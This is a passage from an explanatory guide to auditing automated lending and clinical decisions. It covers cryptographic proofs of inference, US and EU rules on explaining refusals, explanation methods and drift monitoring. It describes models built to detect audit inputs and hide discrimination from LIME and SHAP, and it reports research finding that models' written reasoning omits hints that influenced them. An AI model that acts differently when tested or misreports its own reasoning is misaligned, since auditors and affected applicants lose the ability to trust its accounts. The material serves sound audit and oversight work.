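1. The chip hashes the software that the bank loads into the protected area.
2. That software loads the model file and hashes it.
3. The software makes the decision and hashes the inputs and the output.
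4. The chip signs all of these hashes with a secret key that the bank can't read. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

The auditor learns that a genuine chip ran this software and can inspect the code to confirm that the software used the same model it hashed. Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, but it requires trusting the chip's maker and the design of the protected area. Kao's fixed-size records have an optional field for an attestation's hash. The auditor would still need the signed attestation, because the hash alone doesn't show where it came from.

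A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider then produces a proof that the committed model turns this input into this output, which a verifier can check without seeing the weights or rerunning the model. To build the proof, the provider rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations over whole numbers, and uses a table of permitted results for steps that are hard to write as equations. The verifier sends random challenges, or a hash function generates them, and a provider that cheated anywhere in the calculation has almost no chance of answering them all correctly.

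These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. An early system, zkLLM, took more than 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) gives the figures in the last two rows below and compares Solberg's own system with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

| System | Largest model in these reports | Proving speed on one GPU | Size of a proof | Hides the weights? |
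|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If the bank used a language model of this size for all 4,095 of its mortgage decisions in March, the proofs would cost about $262 and fill more than 500 GiB of storage. The bank's default model is tiny by comparison, so its proofs should cost far less.

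These fast proofs have important limits. Sable proves a whole-number version of the model, because floating-point results depend on the order in which numbers are added. This version's most likely next token differs from the original's about 14% of the time, although its scores on two standard tests are within two percentage points of the original's. An operator would have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions, because a proof about one version is not evidence about the other. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token of an answer.

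Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would leak a secret model's weights, and the bank would reach that number in five months. He therefore intends Sable for models with public weights, and for auditors who can handle large proofs.

Song's system aims to prove that answers came from models as providers already run them, without first converting the models' arithmetic to whole numbers. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that the system hides everything is still incomplete.

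Weaker evidence takes much less computation to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in a Merkle tree, then reveals the values along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The method's security depends on both cryptography and an assumption about how well different models can be told apart by their internal values. It might be enough for routine checks on a vendor, with full proofs reserved for disputes.

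Even a full proof covers only the step from input to output. The bank could feed the model a false income and still produce a valid proof. It could also commit to the wrong model, so its supervisor should receive the commitment when the bank approves the model, before any decisions depend on it. And the bank could run an application several times and keep the answer it preferred. Sable makes this harder by taking its random choices from a seed that the provider doesn't control. But the bank could still reword the prompt and try again, and the proof of the run it kept would be valid. To detect the discarded runs, an auditor would need a count of all runs from outside the log, for example from the vendor's bill.

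## Does the log show why the decision was made?

A replay or a proof can confirm that model 4.2 turned the applicant's data into an 8.7% risk of default. She will still want to know why the bank refused her. A log might offer her any of these answers:

- A *trace* lists the steps the system took. The software fetched her credit report, ran the model, checked rules 12 and 15, and refused.
- A *cause* made a difference to the output. If the software also fetched her postcode to address the letter, the postcode is in the trace but caused nothing.
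- A *justification* is a reason why the bank was entitled to refuse on that ground, such as evidence that borrowers whose debts exceed 43% of their income default more often.

The bank's decision record is a good trace. It also shows the cause of a decision when a written rule determined it, because anyone can read rule 15 and see that 45% is more than 43%. Solozobov doesn't promise as much for machine-learning models, for which his schema records who or what authorised the use of the output but not how the model reached it. The justification is usually elsewhere, in test reports and the minutes of the committee that chose the limit.

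### What US lenders must tell an applicant

Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses consumer credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It doesn't set a fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

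The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" in its letter without adding that it was too short. But the lender must give the real reason, even when the connection to creditworthiness is unclear. The CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

Both of the bank's rules matched, so its letter needs reasons from both. Rule 15 refuses people automatically, and the interpretation requires a lender to name any factor that triggers an automatic refusal. Here that factor is the ratio of debts to income. Rule 12 matched because the model's estimate was above 6%. "Your risk was too high" would explain little more than "you failed our score", so the bank has to name the factors that raised the estimate. It can't just copy the factors that lowered her score at the credit bureau. A different law requires the bank to disclose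 those, and the CFPB doesn't accept them as a substitute.

In May 2022 the CFPB applied these rules to AI in a circular, telling lenders not to use complex algorithms if they then couldn't give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In May 2025 it withdrew this circular and a related one from 2023, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The withdrawal didn't repeal the requirement to give reasons, which is in the regulation itself. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

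The CFPB may since have replaced its withdrawn 2022 circular. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that it issued a new circular on AI underwriting on 5 May 2026. The circular he describes closely resembles the withdrawn one, so a lender should confirm with the CFPB that the new one exists before citing it. The duty to give reasons applies whether or not it does.

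Some states require more. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. A bank can show that data only if it kept the values the model received.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

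The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The leading ruling on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy.

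CK asked how the firm had reached this result. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this explanation didn't match the assessment that had led to her being refused the contract. The case shows the risk that an explanation prepared on request will describe a different calculation from the one used for the decision.

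The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, so a company can't comply by handing over its log. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that a firm must explain its system even if the system is complex. If the two results did differ, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real one.

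The ruling is less helpful to someone who suspects that the explanation is false. A court-appointed expert had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the firm's explanation. Under the ruling, a firm that considers such material a trade secret or other people's personal data must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

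### One refusal, two lists of reasons

A bank that follows the US rules still has some choice over which reasons it gives. For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts at least two ways of finding the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

Suppose model 4.2 gives points for three factors, adds them up and converts the total into a risk of default. A total of 90 points corresponds to the 6% limit, and the applicant has 70.

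| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 30 | 36 | 6 | 50 | 20 |
| Income | 22 | 25 | 3 | 37 | 15 |
| Debts | 18 | 29 | 11 | 31 | 13 |
| Total | 70 | 90 | 20 | 118 | 48 |

A rejected applicant's debts are her main problem when the bank compares her with people who barely passed, but they rank last when it compares her with all applicants. If the bank lists two reasons, the first method gives debts and credit score, and the second gives credit score and income.

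Both lists are correct, but the first gives the reasons she fell short of approval, while the second gives the reasons she scored below the typical applicant. The first seems more useful to someone deciding what to change before applying again.

More complex models don't give each factor a visible number of points, so analysts estimate each factor's contribution from the model's inputs and outputs. SHAP measures how much, on average, the output changes when a factor is added to different combinations of the others. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The estimates depend on the analyst's choices, such as which applicants to use as the baseline in SHAP and how much to alter the copies in LIME.

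In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often such methods conflict. They interviewed 25 data scientists about what they counted as a disagreement, then ran six explanation methods on models trained on four real datasets, including one of German loan applicants. One of their measures was the share of top factors that two methods have in common, which is 50% for the bank's two lists, since credit score is on both. The six methods often disagreed, and the data scientists tended to settle conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

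### Choosing a reason that hides the rule

A dishonest lender can exploit this freedom. Suppose the bank's model also subtracts points for living in one district, where most residents belong to the same ethnic group. The bank could calculate the reasons by several methods and print the list that leaves the district out. Regulation B forbids it to omit a principal reason, but an auditor who sees only the letter can't tell that the bank calculated other lists first.

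A simple summary of the model can hide even more. The bank refused 1,484 applicants in March. Suppose 1,400 of them had debts above the limit and it refused the other 84 only because of where they lived. The explanation "we refuse people with high debts" would seem accurate because it fits 94% of the refusals, but it would leave out all the discrimination. An auditor should therefore always ask to see the cases that an explanation doesn't fit.

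A developer can also build a model that misleads the explanation method. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model with artificial applications, many of which look unlike any real one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model can be designed to detect these artificial cases and decide them without bias, while it discriminates against real people. Testing the model on real applications from the log makes this deception much harder.

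Some discrimination doesn't appear in any list of reasons. If the model never receives an applicant's race, no explanation method will identify race as a factor, but another input may act as a proxy for it. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can do this, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A denial letter that gives "rental history" as the reason could be accurate, and an investigator would find the pattern only by comparing results for different groups across thousands of records. US mortgage lenders already report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex to the government, which makes this comparison possible for mortgages.

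Whether such a pattern is illegal is a separate question. "Disparate impact" is the legal term for when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others, and the CFPB has recently amended how Regulation B treats it. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes the changes as reducing borrowers' protection.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called a chain of thought, could be stored as the explanation for a decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it can't serve as one without further checks. They want evidence that each step affects the answer, that the answer depends on the steps, that no important cause is missing, and that the reasoning is sound.

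In a simple case from earlier research, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 partly by using a kind of internal lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right, but the explanation, though plausible, left out part of what the model had done.

Researchers usually measure omissions from a model's written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a suggestion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions using it. In one such experiment in 2025, the reasoning mentioned using the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

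Newer results vary much more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions and six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged relying on a hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that suggested what the user believed (53.9%).

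Using a keyword count, Young also found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. An operator that stores only the answers would therefore lose most of them. But these percentages depend on the counting method. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A bank's AI agent is more likely to find a hint in a document it opens than in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. The researchers gave each model a hint about a person's preferences, such as their politics or level of expertise, and then a question on which it could take a side. The hint was either in the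 user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the person's emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

The group looked at answers that followed the preference and measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor them. On all 15 models, this happened less often when the clue came from a tool than from a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between tools and messages ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

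The effect on a log can be large. If half the answers follow a clue and the reasoning reports this in 40% of those, then 30% of all cases (0.5 × (1 − 0.4)) contain an influence that the reasoning doesn't report. The clues in this experiment had nothing to do with lending, so its rates may not hold for a loan system. The direction of the result is still discouraging, because a loan agent would receive payslips, bank statements and emails in the same way. AI judges scored the texts, and a second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same pattern.

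Written reasoning may still be useful. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they still recommend reading the reasoning to monitor a system. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts errors into a model's reasoning and checks whether they carry through to the rest of the text. It concludes that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning influences the answer.

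Many developers rely on a model's written reasoning without testing whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, published between April 2024 and June 2025. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's thinking, as did 3 of the 13 on law and finance. These groups are small, and GPT-4o saw only excerpts, so it may have misclassified some papers. A hospital that buys such a tool should still ask whether anyone has tested if the written reasoning reflects how the tool reaches its answers.

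### Testimony and observation

When a model writes an entry in the log, the entry is testimony: a statement by a participant about what it did. When the software around the model writes the entry, it is an observation of an event that the software handled. Suppose the bank uses an AI agent to check incomes and the hospital asks nurses why they dismiss alerts. Their logs might contain these entries:

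| Entry | Written by | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| "I compared the stated income with the payslip" | The agent | The agent produced this sentence |
| Payslip file sent to the agent at 14:07:30, with the file's hash | The software that fetches files for the agent | The agent received this payslip |
| "Patient already on antibiotics" | The nurse who dismissed the alert | The nurse gave this reason |

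If the second entry is missing, the first is probably false. If both are present, the agent had the payslip but may not have used it. The software can record the model's inputs and outputs, but not which inputs affected the decision.

A hash chain protects both kinds of entry equally, which can make testimony look more reliable than it is. An operator should therefore label each entry with its author and never let the agent write the entries that record its own tool calls.

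Solozobov describes a log format for AI agents that deliberately omits the agent's reasoning and records only the action, the policy in force and whether the system allowed the action. This keeps unreliable statements out of the log, but it seems too strict for a bank or hospital. Courts still consider witness statements even though witnesses can be wrong. The agent's reasoning may lead an investigator to a document nobody had thought to check, and the investigator can check a nurse's stated reason against the medication record.

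### Reasons that an outsider can check

Causes are easier to establish by experiment. If the bank has kept the model, the rules and the inputs, it can replay the decision with one input changed and see whether the result changes too. This is a counterfactual test. For the refused loan, it might give these results:

| Change | Risk of default | Debts as share of income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
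| None | 8.7% | 45% | Refuse |
| Debts cut from $2,450 to $2,100 | 7.2% | 39% | Refuse |
| Credit score raised from 641 to 700 | 5.8% | 45% | Refuse |
| Both changes | 4.8% | 39% | Approve |

The table gives the applicant more information than either list of reasons. A letter that mentioned only her debts might lead her to pay off her car loan and apply again, and the bank would still refuse her. The table is also close to what the European Court suggested, and her lawyer can have an independent expert reproduce it.

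The test shows how the model behaves, but not whether its behaviour is fair or sensible. Changing one input at a time would have missed the answer here, and a model with 30 inputs has 435 possible pairs to test. Some combinations are also unrealistic, such as a high income with no employer, and the model's response to them means little.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the tester has to run both versions of the file many times. If an agent recommends refusal in 46 of 50 runs with the applicant's nationality in the file and in 20 of 50 without it, nationality is influencing the result, regardless of what the written reasoning contains.

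A hospital could investigate in the same way why the patient's score reached 34 at 15:00, by resetting each vital sign in turn to its earlier value and checking which change brought the score below 30. If the model belongs to a vendor, the hospital would need a copy it can run on inputs it chooses, and should ask for one in the contract.

The other remedy is to use a model that people can read. If model 4.2 adds up points for three factors, the calculation shows how much each factor contributed, so nobody has to estimate this from outside. Simple models may be less accurate, though the loss is often small with a few well-understood financial inputs. The two conflicting lists of reasons came from a model of this kind, and a readable model can still use a proxy for race. But an auditor can see that it uses the proxy, and can recalculate both lists.

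### What to store at the time

An operator that has kept everything needed for a replay can run new counterfactual tests years later, or try an explanation method that didn't exist when it made the decision. Other evidence exists only at the time of the decision:

- *The reasons as the bank gave them.* Besides the letter, it should keep the method that selected the reasons and the comparison averages in use that day. Averages change as new applicants arrive, so a list calculated next year may differ.
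- *The contribution of each factor*, if the bank used a method such as SHAP, with the baseline and random seed. The draft Annex 22 would require such figures only for test images.
- *The full result of each tool call* that a language model makes. A web page or mailbox may have different contents by the time an investigator looks.
- *The model's written reasoning*, which another run may not reproduce. Some vendors return only a summary of it, and the log should then mark it as a summary.
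- *The human reason.* A nurse who dismisses an alert can choose from a short list in a few seconds. If a lawyer asks her two years later, she will probably have to guess, and by then she will know what happened to the patient.

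## How do logs help to find faults and drift?

A dispute usually concerns one decision record, but engineers search thousands of them for unintended changes in the system's behaviour. Some of these changes come from software faults and others from drift, which means that the system's inputs, outputs or accuracy have changed since an earlier reference period.

### Tracing a rise in refusals

Suppose the bank makes 200 mortgage decisions each working day and normally refuses 36% of applicants. Over four weeks in May, the refusal rate rises to 38%. Because the bank is still using version 4.2 of its default model, loan officers think applicants have become riskier.

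An engineer groups the records by the version of every component, not just the model. Halfway through the four weeks, the bank had installed a new version of the code that prepares the model's inputs.

| Code release | Decisions | Refused | Median monthly income | Median monthly debts | Median credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 2,000 | 720 (36%) | $5,600 | $1,910 | 684 |
| 7.3 | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | $5,310 | $1,900 | 685 |

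Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 100 comparisons. But the two groups also differ in date, so the cause could be something else that happened in the same fortnight, such as a factory closing. The bank could have ruled this out by running both releases at once and giving each a random half of the applications.

Among the inputs, debts and credit scores barely moved, while recorded income fell by about 5%. The engineer splits the records by how often applicants are paid and finds that the whole fall is among people paid every two weeks. A weaker economy would be unlikely to affect only them.

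The engineer then replays 500 applications from after the change on both releases, keeping the model and the rules the same.

| | Refused under 7.3 | Approved under 7.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused under 7.2 | 180 | 0 |
| Approved under 7.2 | 20 | 300 |

Both runs use the same applicants, so a change in applicants can't explain the 20 extra refusals. All 20 people are paid every two weeks. (With a language model, the engineer would need several runs on each release.)

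This replay works only if the bank kept the figure on the payslip. If it had stored only the monthly income that release 7.3 calculated, both runs would start from the same wrong number and give the same result.

Finally, the engineer traces the provenance of one of the 20 refusals. Rule 15 compared debts of $2,160 with a monthly income of $4,800. A conversion step had calculated that income from a two-week payslip for $2,400. Release 7.2 multiplied such payslips by 26 and divided by 12, which gives $5,200. Release 7.3 doubled them, which wrongly assumes that a year has 24 two-week pay periods. The error raised this applicant's debt ratio from 41.5% to 45%, above the limit of 43%.

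The bank can now follow the arrows forwards from the conversion step to every decision that used it, which should reveal about 80 wrongful refusals. It should add corrected decisions to the log and leave the wrong ones in place. The applicant it refused on 12 March isn't among the 80, because release 7.2 handled her application.

Tracking refusal rates by group would have exposed the fault sooner, but few developers seem to do this. Foalem and colleagues counted 5,733 calls to software libraries for responsible AI in their 85 open-source projects. Of these calls, 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness. Even a bank that did monitor fairness might not have thought to group people by how often they are paid.

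### What can drift

The terms for drift are loose. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), about AI medical devices already in use, treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. It is more useful to separate the changes by what the log can reveal about them:

- *Inputs.* A new mortgage broker sends the bank more self-employed applicants, or a hospital opens a cancer ward. The decision records are enough to detect this.
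- *Outputs.* The average risk estimate rises, or the sepsis model sends more alerts per patient. The records reveal this too, but the cause may be new inputs, a new threshold or a fault.
- *The relation between inputs and outcomes.* After a large local employer closes, people with a credit score of 641 and a debt ratio of 45% default more often than similar people used to. The inputs and outputs may look exactly as before, so the bank can detect the change only by finding out who defaulted.

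Input drift isn't necessarily harmful. If the model judges self-employed people just as well, the bank has nothing to fix. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes nearly always makes the model less accurate, and it is the hardest kind of drift to detect.

### The population stability index

Lenders commonly measure input and output drift with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides applicants into bands, usually by score, and compares each band's share in a reference period with its share now:

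`PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)`

Here e_i is the expected share of applicants in band i, taken from the reference period, a_i is the actual share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank chose four bands that each held 25% of applicants when it built the model, and the shares are now 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
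| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |

The total is 0.105. A rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another, because a − e and the logarithm have the same sign, which makes each product positive or zero. But the index doesn't show the direction of the change. If the shares had moved to 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%, the PSI would still be 0.105, although applicants would have become riskier instead of safer.

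By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change that someone should investigate, and anything higher calls for action. A PSI of 0.105 is just high enough to investigate. The cut-offs are a rule of thumb from the credit-scoring industry that textbooks have repeated for at least two decades. They don't correspond to any particular false-alarm rate or loss for the lender.

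How much the index varies by chance depends on the sample sizes and the number of bands, but the cut-offs are the same regardless of either. For samples of n and m people from an unchanged population, the PSI with k bands averages roughly (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With four bands and 100 people in each sample, the average is 0.06, and about 17% of comparisons will exceed 0.1 by chance. With ten bands and the same samples, the average is 0.18, so a small lender would usually see a "moderate change" when nothing had happened. With four bands and 4,000 people in each sample, the average is only 0.0015, so a change far too large to be explained by chance could still count as "little".

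The income fault, for example, raised the bank's refusal rate from 36% to 40%, which gives a PSI of about 0.007. A dashboard with the usual cut-offs would have shown no warning while the bank wrongly refused 80 people.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites du Pisanie and Visagie's argument that an ordinary significance test is too strict, because it requires the population to stay exactly the same and large samples reveal minuscule changes. A lender should care whether the change is big enough to harm the model's predictions. The review therefore proposes tolerating less change when a scorecard's errors would cost the lender more. It also objects to tests that report only "stable" or "not stable". Both points are sensible, but the lender still needs data on outcomes to work out how much harm a given change does.

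### How soon to raise an alarm

The PSI compares two periods, so the bank has to wait for the second one to end. A sequential test updates its result with each new day's records. The best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which came out of factory quality control in the 1950s. It adds up small departures from normal until the total is too large to be plausible as luck:

`S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − r)`

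For the bank, x_t is the percentage of applicants refused on day t. The reference value r is usually halfway between the normal level and the level the bank wants to catch, so to detect a rise from 36% to 40% it would use 38%. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of good days doesn't build up credit that would hide a later problem. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit, h. Here are the first six days after the faulty release, with h set at 10:

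| Day | Refused | Refused minus 38 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 37% | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 42% | +4 | 6 |
| 4 | 40% | +2 | 8 |
| 5 | 39% | +1 | 9 |
| 6 | 42% | +4 | 13: alarm |

None of these days is unusual on its own, because with 200 decisions a day, the rate reaches 42% about one day in 25 even when the system is working normally.

Choosing h means balancing false alarms against delay in detecting a fault. The figures below come from a standard approximation, which assumes that decisions are independent. In the last column, the fault causes eight wrongful refusals a day.

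| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the fault | Wrongful refusals before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 working days | 3.1 days | 25 |
| 10 | 175 working days | 5.5 days | 44 |
| 15 | About 4 years | 8.0 days | 64 |
| 20 | More than 20 years | 10.5 days | 84 |

A limit of 10 or 15 looks reasonable for one measure, but a bank might track 50, such as the refusal rate in each region and the median of each input. If the limit gives a false alarm every 175 days on each measure, the engineers would get one every three or four days and would probably start to ignore the alarms. Clinicians have the same problem with warnings. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* discusses software that flags scans on which a radiology model may be unreliable, and points out that unnecessary flags could add to radiologists' mental burden and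 reduce their trust in the system.

CUSUM also relies on a fixed baseline. If riskier people apply for mortgages every January, the test will raise an alarm every January unless the bank adjusts the reference value for the season.

### Outcomes that are missing, late or altered

To measure accuracy, the operator has to compare each output with what happened afterwards. For many decisions, the operator can't do this even from a complete log.

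In March the bank approved 2,611 applicants and refused 1,484. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so the bank will learn outcomes for at most 64% of its decisions. If the model begins to refuse reliable borrowers, its record will not get worse, because the bank counts defaults only among the people it approved. Credit bureau data may show that some refused applicants got a mortgage elsewhere and kept up the payments, but this covers only people another lender thought safe. The cleanest remedy is to approve a small random share of applicants just beyond the limit and see whether they repay. The lender would lose money when they default, and it would need to be sure that it was treating applicants fairly.

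Even for approved loans, the outcomes arrive late. Suppose the bank counts a loan as bad if the borrower falls 90 days behind within two years. For a loan made on 12 March 2026, it will know the outcome in March 2028, a month before Regulation B would let it delete the application file. By then it may have replaced the model. Solozobov lists this delay among six ways that evidence about a decision system loses its value. Missed payments in the first few months are an earlier signal, though they may have different causes from later defaults.

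In hospitals the outcome is usually known within days, but the alert may have changed it. Suppose the sepsis model sends alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond with early antibiotics and prevent 15 of these cases. The log will then contain 25 alerts followed by sepsis and 75 that look false, so the model's precision seems to be 25% instead of 40%. A worse model that flagged the same patients too late to help them would look better, because all 40 would develop sepsis. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments "confounding medical interventions".

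An alert can also make the model look better than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis from the records using the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone ordered a laboratory culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient with signs of organ trouble, the patient may be counted as a sepsis case without having sepsis, and the alert will seem correct.

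A harmful model can make its own predictions come true too. If it predicts that a patient will die even with treatment, and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient may die and the prediction will count as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines when this happens and concludes that a fall in measured accuracy after a model goes into use can be a good sign. It also finds that a model whose predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after deployment is no use for choosing treatments, because if 30% of a group fell ill before doctors had the predictions and 30% still do, acting on the predictions hasn't helped that group.

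An operator can reduce these problems by logging the times of every alert, test order and treatment, so that an analyst can discard scores that came after a doctor had already acted. A hospital can also run a model before putting it into use, storing the scores without showing them to anyone. Once clinicians rely on the alerts, though, it is hard to justify withholding some of them to get a clean comparison.

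### What the sepsis evaluations found

An independent check of stored scores can reveal a lot about a model, as one did for the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021) compared the model's stored scores with actual cases of sepsis in 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

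They measured accuracy mainly with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). It caught the other 843, about one for every eight stays with an alert. Only 183 of the patients it identified had sepsis that clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

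This was not drift, because the model may never have been any better at Michigan. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores recorded after clinicians had acted. They could do this only because the hospital had kept timestamped scores and treatment orders. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

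If the alerts prevented some cases of sepsis, the model would look worse than it was. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* raises this possibility about the Michigan result, and prevention may explain a little of that result. But for the model to have truly caught 60% of cases, its alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 other cases, twice the number it is known to have caught, which seems implausible.

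Other hospitals also found the first version weak, including the two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). According to Tuttle and colleagues, its AUC in published tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The second version, which Epic released in 2022, uses a different type of model and adds local tuning. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems after it had gone into use. The old version was still running silently in the background on the same patients, which is a good way to compare versions.

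| Where and when | Version | Stays or visits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 198,494 | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |

The second version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The test left out patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises that scores are unreliable then. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

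Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have changed doctors' behaviour and so inflated the results. Reassuringly, they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch. All four systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

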